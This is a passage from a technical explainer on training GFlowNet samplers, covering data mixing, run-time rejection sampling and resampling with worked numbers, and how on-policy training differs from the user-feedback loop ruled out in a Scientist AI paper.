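Mixing on-policy and off-policy data avoids extreme weights. If at least a fifth of every batch comes from a source that covers the sampler's errors well, the coverage factor in Hu and colleagues' bound is at most five times that source's own factor. The rest of the batch can come from the sampler itself, so that training still includes the hypotheses it will produce. Mixing also reduces the effect of skewed replay. If half the training on A and B comes from the sampler, which draws them equally, and half from replay that draws B 90% of the time, the shared value is 2.6,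 close to the 2.5 that gives the right total. This closeness is partly luck, since with scores of 1 and 100 the same mixture gives 25, while the right value is 50.5.

### Corrections at run time

A developer can also correct the sampler's output after training by using rejection sampling. For each draw, the program divides the draw's score by the sampler's flow estimate for it, then keeps the draw with probability equal to that ratio divided by the largest possible ratio. The table applies this to the sampler with a shared value of 3.48. The last row gives the correct probabilities if B's score of 4 should have been 1.

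| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's draws | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| After rejection | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Correct if B deserves a score of 1 | 14% | 14% | 71% |

The program keeps 73% of the draws, and those match the learned scores exactly. The correction removes the error that A inherited but makes B's own error more prominent. If B's score is wrong, the share of misplaced probability falls only from 30% to 26%. Run-time corrections can undo the bias from training, but they can't make the result better than the learned score.

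Resampling does not require knowing the largest ratio. The program draws a large batch, then picks from it with probabilities proportional to the ratios. Here a batch of 1,000 is equivalent to about 850 perfect draws, so the correction loses little precision.

Both methods fail when a mode is almost missing. If the sampler draws the crack theory once in a million times, its ratio is 250,000, while the ratios of the gauge and seal theories are 1. Exact rejection sampling would keep about one draw in 200,000. An operator who doesn't know about the crack theory would take 1 as the largest ratio and keep every draw. A batch of 1,000 would have a 99.9% chance of containing no crack theory, and every draw in such a batch would have the same ratio, as it would with a perfect sampler. The correction therefore works best on moderate errors in hypotheses that the sampler already produces, and training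 has to correct the rest.

Local search can also correct draws at run time, depending on the rule for keeping a rebuilt hypothesis. Kim and colleagues describe two rules for their training search. One accepts or rejects changes at random in a way that moves the hypotheses toward the target proportions, and the other keeps only improvements. Repeating the second rule at run time would turn each draw into the highest-scoring hypothesis nearby and bring back much of the problem with argmax.

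### Two meanings of training on one's own outputs

The 2026 Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues rules out an "on-policy feedback loop" as part of consequence-invariant training. This rule concerns only answers that people have used, so it does not forbid on-policy training of a GFlowNet.

A GFlowNet that trains on its own draws doesn't need any such answers. During training, the sampler proposes a hypothesis, such as a cracked pipe. The program computes the hypothesis's score from the prior and a fixed set of data, and the update compares that score with the sampler's probability of proposing it. The update doesn't depend on anyone using the sampler. The rule would instead forbid, for example, restarting the pump on the system's advice and then reinforcing that advice because the plant's managers were pleased with the result.

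Off-policy training can break the rule too. Suppose a company fills a replay buffer with the explanations its customers rated most helpful. Training on them is off-policy because the current sampler didn't draw them, but the customers' reactions to deployed answers determine what the network learns.
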